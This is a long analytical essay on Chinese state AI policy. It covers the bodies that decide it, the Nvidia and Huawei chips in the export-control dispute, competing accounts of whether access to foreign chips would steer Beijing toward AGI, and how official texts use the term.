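# What drives Chinese state AI strategy: chip access, AGI ambitions, and cyber, industrial and military goals

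## Who decides China's AI policy, and which chips are in dispute?

China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since 2017. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls, which ban sales or require a licence for them, to restrict China's access to the chips that the largest AI systems need. If Washington lifted these controls and let Nvidia, the American designer of the most capable AI chips, sell its best products to any Chinese buyer, Beijing might try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive work. Or Beijing might do more of what it already does: put existing AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, fund a Chinese chip industry, and equip its police, spies and armed forces. The choice would depend on what China's leaders want, which is a separate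 question from what its engineers can build.

### Party, government and army

A small group at the top of the Communist Party would make the choice. The Politburo is the Party's council of senior officials, and Xi Jinping heads its inner circle, the seven-member Standing Committee. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, mapped the system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) for Americans preparing to negotiate with it. He places real political power with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. He warns that outsiders can see little of the turf wars and calls parts of his map informed speculation.

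The State Council is the government's cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang. It issued both major AI development programmes: the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and AI Plus, the August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. The ministries and agencies below it write almost all the AI regulations.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that Xi created in 2023, sits above the ministries. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member, vice premier and long-time aide to Xi. The Party did not advertise his appointment, which Zheng reported in 2024 in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, after state media mentioned the title in an account of a speech. According to Buckley and Barnes, who cover China and intelligence for The New York Times, the commission coordinates the national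 effort to overcome Western technology restrictions and close the gap with the United States in compute, the processing capacity that AI models need. It publishes neither its budget nor its plans, but Ding's speeches give some idea of its brief. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance*, he told the country's leading scientists to mobilise resources nationwide for core technologies and to match the supply of innovation to industrial demand.

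Several agencies handle the day-to-day work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, leads the implementation of AI Plus. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership also made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy across ministries, though nobody announced the role and he could not establish how it works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI models and has focused mainly on political content for most of the past five years. It has close access to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission now chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

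The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, tests AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Current and former officials from outside China told Buckley and Barnes anonymously that the minister, Chen Yixin, also set up a team reporting directly to him to help overcome export controls, partly by helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. China has dismissed related spying allegations as fabrication. The armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, not the State Council. The commission has its own Equipment Development Department and Science and Technology Committee, which Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* counts among the important institutions for joining military and civilian technology.

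No one in Sheehan's survey is assigned responsibility for AGI. The Ministry of Science and Technology comes closest. It houses the office of Ding's commission, and Sheehan would take any conversation about AI's long-term scientific direction there.

### What a plan, an opinion and a readout each carry

Evidence about Chinese intentions comes mostly from official documents, some of which carry much more weight than others. The five-year plan has the strongest legal standing. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026 and passed a law the same day on how such plans work. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the legislature approves it.

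Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the adopted text with its three drafts. Under the adopted law, all other government plans must follow the five-year plan, and ministries and localities must make policies that fit its industrial priorities. Central government money goes first to the major tasks and projects the plan names, within the ordinary budget rules. Implementation of the plan is an "important reference" in evaluating localities and ministries. Any change to the plan needs the Party centre's consent and a vote of the legislature's standing committee.

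In practice, the system is looser than that sounds. The research firm China Policy's *Two Sessions* points out that the mechanisms linking plans to budgets remain underdeveloped and that the penalties for unauthorised changes are too vague to be effective. Drafters also divide targets into binding and indicative ones, and China Policy notes that officials face strict accountability only for the binding ones. A clause about "exploring" something has neither a number nor a deadline. The clause in the 2026 plan that comes closest to mentioning AGI is of this kind, and the Chinese term it uses can also mean just "general-purpose AI".

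A State Council "opinion" (*yijian*) is an instruction from the cabinet to ministries and provinces. It is not a statute, so a company that ignores one does not break the law by doing so. AI Plus took this form (Geopolitechs, *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*). How much an opinion matters depends on whether an agency is responsible for it and whether superiors check on progress. A month before the AI Plus opinion came out, Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, described the initiative as a "policy meme", a rallying cry with no division of duties among ministries. That description no longer quite fits, because the NDRC is now in charge of carrying it out.

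A readout is the summary that state media publish after the Politburo meets or holds a study session. It has no legal force and usually assigns no money, but officials read it to learn the leadership's position. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* translates the readout of the Politburo's 2025 session on AI. In it, Xi called AI a strategic technology and conceded that China had shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies.

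The plan has the most legal weight, the opinion has much less, and the readout has none. Their political order is closer to the reverse, because the Party sets its line before any plan is drafted. A readout is good evidence of what leaders want their officials to hear, but a project named in the plan is better evidence of what they are prepared to fund.

### How provinces and companies respond

Local governments turn these signals into targets and subsidies. Liaoning, a north-eastern province of old heavy industry, responded to AI Plus with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, centred on Shenyang and Dalian. Singer and Sheehan describe similar behaviour after the 2017 plan, when localities and state firms bought and promoted AI to show that they were advancing the leadership's priorities. At a technology park outside Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026, the municipal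 government gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of New York Times reporting.

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local officials racing to build data centres to hit their targets, often with little regard to power supply or demand. The plan's provisions on the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure return more of that decision to the central government. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* similarly describes the planning law as part of a longer effort to take back discretion from localities and ministries. A burst of local AI spending is therefore weak evidence of what Xi himself wants, since he is trying to stop some of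 it.

The government can instruct state-owned companies more directly. In February 2026, Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the agency that supervises the central state firms, told them to be key providers of computing infrastructure, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

Private firms mostly respond to prices. Charles Sun of Yale, in the same DigiChina forum, lists some of the incentives: a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products in government procurement, and energy subsidies that have reportedly cut power bills by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI processors. Zhipu, a model developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because public-sector contracts had begun to require it. On Sun's account, the state makes its preferred choices cheaper rather than ordering firms to build particular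 models.

The state also has blunter tools, such as the small "golden share" stakes that a CAC-controlled fund holds in companies including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Asia Society says the fund acquired these stakes under government pressure. But companies and scholars can also influence the state. After the CAC drafted very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and the July 2023 version was much softer. A Chinese AI company's actions are therefore an imperfect guide to what the state wants.

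### Training, running and the chips in dispute

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. Training a leading model might plausibly take 10²⁶ operations. One modern chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this. A hundred thousand such chips could in theory finish in twelve days, but in practice they would take several weeks because they spend part of their time waiting for one another. Each chip works on a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips must exchange results before each adjustment.

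The links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips, so processors scattered over many cities or divided among dozens of companies cannot easily do the job of one large cluster with the same number of processors. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the speed of Nvidia's own linking technology as up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for a common general-purpose standard. Huawei's custom network for 384 of its chips has less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth.

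Running a finished model, called inference, spreads easily across many sites because a single chip or a small group can answer a user's request. The chip must fetch the model's numbers from memory to produce each piece of text, and the speed of that transfer, called memory bandwidth, often limits it more than processing power does. Chinese companies already divide their hardware between inference and training. Blablová and Rahman cite ByteDance and Tencent as planning to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

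Most of the argument over sales has concerned three Nvidia chips and the Huawei chip that competes with them.

| Chip | Processing power (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 990 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B30A | about 1,250 (estimate) | about 4 (estimate) |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 |

The 910C figures come from Blablová and Rahman. The H200 row is based on *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), which credits the H200 with about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The H20 row uses Nvidia's specification. Press reports in August 2025 described the B30A, a design for the Chinese market, as half of Nvidia's larger B300, so its row halves the B300's figures.

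Nvidia weakened the H20 to stay within American limits. It has about a fifth of the processing power of Huawei's 910C but more memory bandwidth, so it suits running models far better than training them. The H200 and the B30A would add meaningfully to training capacity. The 910C's specifications are not so far behind the H200's, but in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek it achieved only about 60% of the performance of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. As of April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan still ranked the 910C as China's best chip, and Huawei itself forecast that its chips would improve more slowly than Nvidia's.

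None of the four is strictly a frontier foreign chip. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, already had three times the 910C's processing power. Since December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the real dispute has been over good chips a generation behind the best, so it offers only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do with the best ones.

The number of chips matters as much as their quality. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has nine to twelve times China's total AI compute, and that the US rules of January 2026 could allow exports of as many as two million H200s to China. Estimates of China's own output vary widely. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

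### What would count as aiming for AGI

AGI-oriented development means state policy that makes reaching AGI a goal and concentrates money, chips and authority on it. General enthusiasm for AI does not qualify, and neither do the ambitions of a founder like DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who has said publicly that he wants to build AGI but does not speak for the state. An outside observer could look for four signs of such a policy: a dated AGI target, a single responsible body with a budget, chips pooled in a few very large training clusters, and willingness to depend on other countries in order to build larger models.

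A dated AGI target would have to name a year and a level of ability. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, argues that China nearly has one already, and that AI Plus wrote "AGI-linked targets" into the benchmarks for national modernisation. But a benchmark for AI adoption should not count, since a country could meet it with systems far short of AGI. Jamestown argues more convincingly that Chinese leaders see frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as reinforcing each other. If so, heavy spending on applications is not evidence against an AGI goal, and whether China has such a goal must be judged more on other evidence.

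Ding's commission is the obvious candidate for the responsible body. It outranks the ministries, and Xi created it to organise laboratories and companies around national priorities. During his February visit to the technology park, Xi praised this ability to pick a strategic goal and concentrate resources on it. But the commission's remit covers all of science and technology and its budget is secret, so the lack of a visible AGI programme there is only weak evidence that none exists.

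Clusters are harder to hide because they need buildings, power lines and cooling large enough to be noticed. The 2026 plan mentions exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would fit an AGI push. It also includes a national computing network to send work to underused data centres. This makes better use of existing chips, mostly for running models and for smaller projects, but it does not provide the large number of tightly linked processors that a very large training run needs.

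The clearest sign that China's leaders put larger AI models ahead of self-reliance would be letting Huawei lose orders so that Chinese laboratories could train those models on Nvidia hardware. Self-reliance is the Party's stated goal of producing critical technology without foreign suppliers, and it applies above all to chips. In January 2026 Xi told the Politburo to take "extraordinary measures" to win core technologies. Smuggling shows that the state wants foreign chips, but not whether it would accept depending on them, because a government can buy covertly to cover a shortage while it builds its own industry, without intending to rely on the supplier for the next generation.

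## Why might foreign chips change what Chinese leaders want from AI?

The chip-access claim is that obtaining frontier foreign chips would move Chinese leaders toward AGI-oriented development. This is a claim about what they want, whereas most of the American argument over exports is about what China could build. A typical example is *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. *2028* argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to keep up with American ones but lack the compute, and it cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026. The London think tank Chatham House answers in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that smuggling and better algorithms let Chinese developers work around the shortage. Neither argument establishes what Beijing would do with extra chips.

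Governments seldom adopt goals that look out of reach, so if foreign chips change what China can build, they might also change what its leaders think is worth attempting. This could happen in at least three ways. There are also three reasons to doubt it: leaders may lack the conviction, being denied chips may persuade them more than getting them would, or new chips may only ease a shortage.

### From more chips to a new goal

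The most familiar argument that foreign chips would change Chinese leaders' goals is that China stresses applications because it lacks the chips to do otherwise. Chinese companies control about 10% of the world's AI compute and American companies about 70%, according to Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs. On this view, Chinese officials now get more from putting existing models into factories and hospitals than from giant training runs, where American companies can outspend them. If the shortage ended, those runs would appeal to Chinese officials as much as they do to American companies. "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters," says a character in a debate staged in 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

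Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deploying AI to constraints that come largely from US export controls. Chan's 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, attributes it to limited compute and capital, but also to Beijing's own policy priorities. If he is right, ending the compute shortage would still leave those priorities in place. American Affairs, a policy journal, urges readers to consider that the Chinese state may sincerely want to spread AI through the economy, rather than be settling for second best.

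China's leaders favoured AI applications before there was any chip shortage, which counts against scarcity as the explanation. Around the time of the 2017 plan, they mostly understood AI through particular uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese companies could then buy any chip Nvidia made. But policymakers did not yet see what generative AI could do. The American controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so China's leaders have never had both a clear view of modern AI and unrestricted access to the best chips.

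China came closest to having plentiful foreign chips in the year before October 2023, when Nvidia could still lawfully sell it the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip links. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 790,000 of them in China. No state AGI programme followed. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips is what keeps Chinese leaders from pursuing AGI, but it is weak evidence, because a year is a short time for a government that plans five years at a time.

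Foreign chips could also change Chinese leaders' minds through the models they make possible. Companies could use the chips for larger training runs, and one run could produce a model that impresses its users so much that leaders conclude AGI is near and reorganise policy around it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as relieved that China does not seem very "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming soon. It also quotes him as fearing that China will become convinced late, because latecomers pay more to catch up.

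In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* (October 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that selling the B30A would make China much more likely to reach AGI first. He quoted an estimate that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more than one built from Nvidia's flagship. He also thought that China had turned down the weaker H20 partly because its leaders were "not yet" AGI-pilled. But his argument is about China's ability to build AGI. He does not claim that having the chips would change its leaders' minds, so the demonstration route needs another source for that step.

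Seeing a strong Chinese model has made some people take AGI more seriously. Zhu Xiaohu, a Chinese venture capitalist who had dismissed AGI advocates as "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. But DeepSeek had worked with fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals, which suggests that a Chinese lab can impress sceptics without matching American access to chips. Chinese leaders can also watch American models. They first used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能, "AGI" or "general-purpose AI") at the Politburo in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and no Chinese training run had prompted it. A powerful Chinese model would be one more piece of evidence among many, though ministries could use it themselves and would find it harder to dismiss as foreign hype.

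Leaders who are impressed by a model may also respond by controlling who gets it, even if they don't believe in AGI. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model, ChinaTalk's staff imagined how Beijing would handle a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Their scenarios in *Kimi and Xi* ranged from letting companies release such models freely to nationalising them. In ChinaTalk's related discussion *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu expected the state to manage access, with ministries and central state firms getting it first. Beijing took a milder step in October when, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it proposed licensing the export of 23 AI technologies, including some models with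 at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The remaining route is political. A laboratory with plentiful chips could train better models and become a national champion, and its founder could then argue for AGI in meetings with the leadership. The closest test is the case of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi within weeks of his company's breakthrough in January 2025. As far as an outsider can tell, the meetings did not change policy. Liang and Li had supposedly discussed the premier's annual work report, but ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that the report went on to promote AI Plus, the wide use of large models and AI-equipped phones and computers. The sceptic also notes that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi.

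Chinese companies sometimes influence policy, as they did with the 2023 generative AI rules, but in that case they wanted fewer restrictions, which is easier to ask for than a new national goal. The state also puts pressure on the labs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned and dependent on the expectation that the state will back it financially. Asia Society also found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". A founder who lobbied for AGI in that sense could present it as an extension of AI Plus, and officials could agree without changing their strategy.

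### A million chips and no giant cluster

The most direct argument that China isn't short of chips comes from a ChinaTalk debate between two characters, a Believer, who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic says nobody in China is building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were by then. The Believer blames export controls. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small, underused ones, and concludes that the real bottleneck is "belief in AGI". The Believer then points to the $47 billion third round of the state's semiconductor fund, and the Skeptic answers that narrower economic or military concerns could justify that too. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic the winner, but warned that the debate reflected the arguments of early 2025 and could soon be out of date.

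A million chips would make ten clusters of 100,000, and a million is a plausible figure. CSIS projected that China would acquire 1.9 million weakened Nvidia chips and 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025 combined, although American officials put Huawei's output far lower.

The ten clusters amount to considerably fewer once chip quality is taken into account. The American cluster that set the standard, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, used about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. An H100 has nearly seven times the processing power of an H20, so if all the million chips had been H20s, they would have equalled about 150,000 H100s, or one and a half Memphis clusters. If half had been Huawei 910Cs, which did 60% of an H100's work in DeepSeek's tests, the total would have equalled about 375,000 H100s, or almost four clusters. Even that estimate is too high, because most of Huawei's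 chips in 2024 were the older 910B. Matching Memphis with H20s alone would have taken about 670,000 of them in a single project.

So China had enough processing power for at least one cluster on the American scale, and probably fewer than four. The practical number was lower still, because engineers cannot easily network Huawei's and Nvidia's chips together for one training run, and many of the chips were already in use answering users' requests.

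Divided ownership explains much of why the chips were scattered. Internet companies bought chips for their own services, and state firms and government agencies habitually kept their computing on their own premises. A contributor to the DigiChina forum blames that habit for fragmented data centres that compete for the same limited supply of chips. No single buyer could spare enough chips for a cluster the size of the one in Memphis. Ownership accounts for what the market did in 2024, but not for why the state didn't intervene. A government that believed AGI was close could have made the owners pool their chips, and the Chinese government has more power to do that than most.

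The Skeptic doesn't clearly separate what investors believe from what the state believes. The Skeptic complains that "no investor is stepping up", and private investors did pay for the giant clusters in the United States, but the doubts of Chinese investors reveal little about the Politburo. Another of the Skeptic's examples is better evidence about the state. When the industry ministry, MIIT, made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, the projects it described were for data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth as many as in the Memphis cluster. A country adding a million chips a year could have built something larger if its officials had thought it urgent.

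As a rough model, suppose leaders will pool chips for AGI if *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance they give a giant training run of getting China to AGI, *V* is what they think AGI is worth, and *C* is the cost of the run, including the other uses they give up. Weak chips make *C* large. A government with a high *p* would have pooled its chips anyway, so the scattering of chips in 2024 is good evidence that Beijing's *p* was not high. But a government with a middling *p* would have left weak chips scattered and might pool strong ones. The chip-access claim is about this kind of government, and the Skeptic's argument does not rule it out.

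The claim that foreign chips could lead Chinese leaders to pursue AGI is weaker if they are already committed to it. The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has quietly become central to Chinese strategy. After the release of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, The Wire China called the view that China is "not AGI-pilled" a misconception. If that is true of the leadership as well as the laboratories, foreign chips would help leaders pursue AGI but would not be the reason they want it.

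CSIS considered the same kinds of chips as ChinaTalk but reached the opposite conclusion, expecting Beijing to centralise them so that at least one laboratory could keep up with the United States. Its main evidence is the national computing network, which had a 2025 target of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second. By CSIS's own conversion rate, that equals about 75,000 H100s spread across the whole country rather than in one training cluster. CSIS also warns that China could hide a large cluster's power use within that of an aluminium smelter, and that Americans might learn of a breakthrough one to two years late. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the absence of a visible cluster, though it isn't evidence that a hidden one exists.

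### When denial does the persuading

Refusing to sell chips could also make AI a higher priority for Beijing by making Chinese leaders fear falling behind. If Washington is willing to give up billions of dollars in sales to keep Nvidia's chips out of China, a Chinese official may reasonably infer that the chips matter a great deal. Liu (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* that American containment is fuelling Xi's plans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a related argument about rhetoric in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see no clear sign that China is racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

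The export controls have plainly made self-reliance more urgent for Chinese leaders, but it is much less clear whether they have made AGI more attractive. Xi set up the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, soon after the controls began. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a Party journal of technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading", according to Buckley and Barnes. But the effort these officials describe is aimed at chips and at AI in general. Chen called for advances in AI innovation, industry and applications, which would fit a policy with no AGI goal. The drive for Chinese chips also predates the controls, since Beijing launched its first semiconductor fund in 2014.

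AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, turns the denial account into a story. In it, China starts to take AGI seriously while it is short of chips, which is the opposite of what the chip-access claim predicts. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, relies on smuggled, older and domestic chips, and trails the best American models by about six months. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he starts to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by one company. The collective gets almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a vast site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The intelligence agencies also plan to steal the leading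 American model.

The group got the material conditions roughly right. Kahl's figure of around ten percent is close to its 12%. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, a report from December 2026, puts Chinese models around six months behind American ones. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's compute and remote access to data centres abroad provides nearly a quarter. The American allegation that Chinese intelligence spied on Nvidia's chief executive, which Beijing denies, would also fit the story.

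The political conversion did not happen when expected. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai were still separate companies at the end of 2026, and the same December report describes these smaller laboratories as needing a constant supply of new models to raise money, which a nationalised collective would not need to do. In July, nationalisation was still one of ChinaTalk's hypothetical scenarios. Beijing had also in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which would be a strange choice for a leader trying to send every spare chip to one site.

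Some events moved in the scenario's direction. In September a top official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. In November an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers took it as the journal's own view. Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race, though October's draft export curbs are a step toward more control.

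China was short of chips and behind, as the AI Futures Project's scenario assumed, but the national AGI project that the scenario predicted did not visibly follow. It is fair to count this miss because the AI Futures Project considered its picture of events through 2026 much better grounded than what came after. The miss is evidence against the strong version of the denial account, in which falling behind is enough to persuade Chinese leaders to pursue AGI, though it does not show that plentiful chips would have persuaded them.

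The last possibility is that new chips would relieve a shortage without changing the leadership's goals. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said that his company's computing deficit could grow more severe over the next two years, so there is already demand for the first foreign chips to arrive. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to ensure that Huawei sells all the chips it makes, whatever Washington allows, because Beijing regards reliance on foreign suppliers as a problem in itself. If he is right, access to foreign chips would not change Beijing's chip policy, let alone its AGI policy. This account explains what Beijing has done so far with the fewest assumptions. It is less useful for predicting how leaders would react to a Chinese model that led the world, because they have not yet seen one.

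### What the export-control debate needs to know, and what each account predicts

American supporters and opponents of export controls both assume an answer to this question, often without arguing for it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat China's aims as one of the unknowns that should determine strategy, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If superintelligence is achievable and China is racing for it, they would tighten controls as far as Washington can enforce them. In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the case for selling rests on a judgment that AI progress had plateaued, which models like Mythos soon made hard to defend. If access to chips changes Chinese goals, each sale gives China both more compute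 and a stronger wish to use it for AGI, and the case for controls is stronger than their supporters usually claim. If denial changes Chinese goals, controls help create the rival they are meant to hold back. If neither does, the argument depends on military risk, lost sales and how fast Chinese models improve. The answer matters beyond chips because many Americans believe their country cannot slow its own AI development unless China does. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough, which she blames on a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements.

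Three other accounts explain the strategy without AGI. The industrial account is that Beijing wants higher productivity and its own chip industry. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) adds that China's advantage in factory data depends less and less on having the newest hardware. The cyber account is that the state wants AI for hacking, network defense and domestic security. The military account is that it wants better sensing, decisions and weapons. Each account gives Beijing a reason to want good chips, so a large order from Nvidia would not by itself support the chip-access claim.

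The table shows what each account predicts would happen if frontier foreign chips became freely available to Chinese buyers. The denial account is an exception because its main predictions are about what happens while the chips are withheld. Nearly all the accounts predict high total spending, so spending is a poor way to tell them apart. The best ways are the size of the largest training cluster and Beijing's willingness to let Huawei lose orders.

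| Account | Official texts | Chip purchases | Cluster size | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity explanation | Emphasis moves from applications to frontier models soon after chips arrive | As many as Nvidia will sell, even at Huawei's expense | Very large training clusters within a year or two | Shifts from adoption to training |
| Demonstration | Little change until a striking Chinese model appears, then a sharp one | Commercial at first, then a state-backed rush | Companies build large clusters, then the state pools them | Jumps after the model, not after the chips |
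| Company lobbying | Leaders take up the laboratories' language about AGI | Import permits for favoured laboratories | One or two very large company clusters | State money goes to those companies |
| Missing conviction | AGI stays vague and undated | Enough for ordinary commercial demand | Chips stay scattered | Broad, across many technologies |
| Denial | AI rises in priority after each new restriction and eases after sales | Smuggling and domestic orders while controls last | Pooling is likeliest under shortage | Rises with restrictions, mostly on chips |
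| Relief without new goals | No change | Imports fill shortages while Huawei keeps its orders | Somewhat larger, with much of the capacity running models | Little change in its direction |
| Industrial | Adoption targets and self-reliance | Limited imports, with protection for Chinese chipmakers | Many medium-sized sites | Factories, robots and chip plants |
| Cyber | Security threats and control of powerful models | Agencies buy what they need but distrust foreign hardware | A few restricted sites | Security budgets, mostly secret |
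| Military | Intelligentized warfare and joint civilian-military work | Covert or through intermediaries | Secure sites of moderate size, and chips inside weapons | Defence procurement |

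## What have China's leaders said about AGI?

Chinese officials and companies take their cues from published plans and meeting readouts, so leaders who wanted the whole system to work toward AGI would eventually have to say so in one. The phrase they would use is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". It appears in the 2017 AI development plan, the readout of an April 2023 Politburo meeting and the March 2026 Five-Year Plan. The phrase gets only a brief mention in each, and foreign analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from these mentions.

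### One entry in the 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 plan uses the phrase once, in a box of research topics. The last item under the first topic, "big data intelligence theory", is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The Jamestown Foundation translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and dates China's interest in general intelligence from it. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four China specialists, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". "Data models" is a mistake, since 数学模型 means mathematical models, but "common" is defensible. In Chinese, 通用 ("general" or "in common use") can describe either the AI or the models. The item may therefore refer to a mathematics of general AI, or to mathematics that would serve many kinds of AI.

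Other passages in the plan favour the modest reading. The drafters also used 通用 for general-purpose chips (高端通用芯片) and for standards common to military and civilian AI. When they meant human-level ability, they said so explicitly, calling for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). This meant people and machines working together rather than a machine that can do all cognitive work by itself. Jamestown counts the plan's call for "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力) as a further sign of AGI, but in machine learning, generalization usually means only that a system performs well on data it was not trained on.

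None of the plan's dated targets is for general AI. The plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. According to the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate, the government then spent only about $300 million on its "AI megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

### From the Politburo to the provinces

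Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. He urged scientists to enter the field's "uncharted zones" but, as Jamestown acknowledges, did not use the phrase "general artificial intelligence". The city of Beijing was quicker to adopt it, backing a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020 together with the science and education ministries and two leading universities. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task was to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so the phrase in its name plainly means something close to AGI.

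The Politburo took up the phrase in April 2023, when it stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and an "innovation ecosystem" around it, in ChinaTalk's translation. Party newspapers usually explain such announcements to officials afterwards. A couple of months later, an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能, which it described as systems that can do many tasks and are still in their "early stages". It did not mention AI that could outthink people. ChinaTalk's Believer replies that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI too, because AGI was just about all anyone was talking about that spring. They may have, but the article is the nearest thing to an official definition from that time. It is limited evidence, though, because an opinion article does not bind the Politburo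 and this one came out well before DeepSeek's success.

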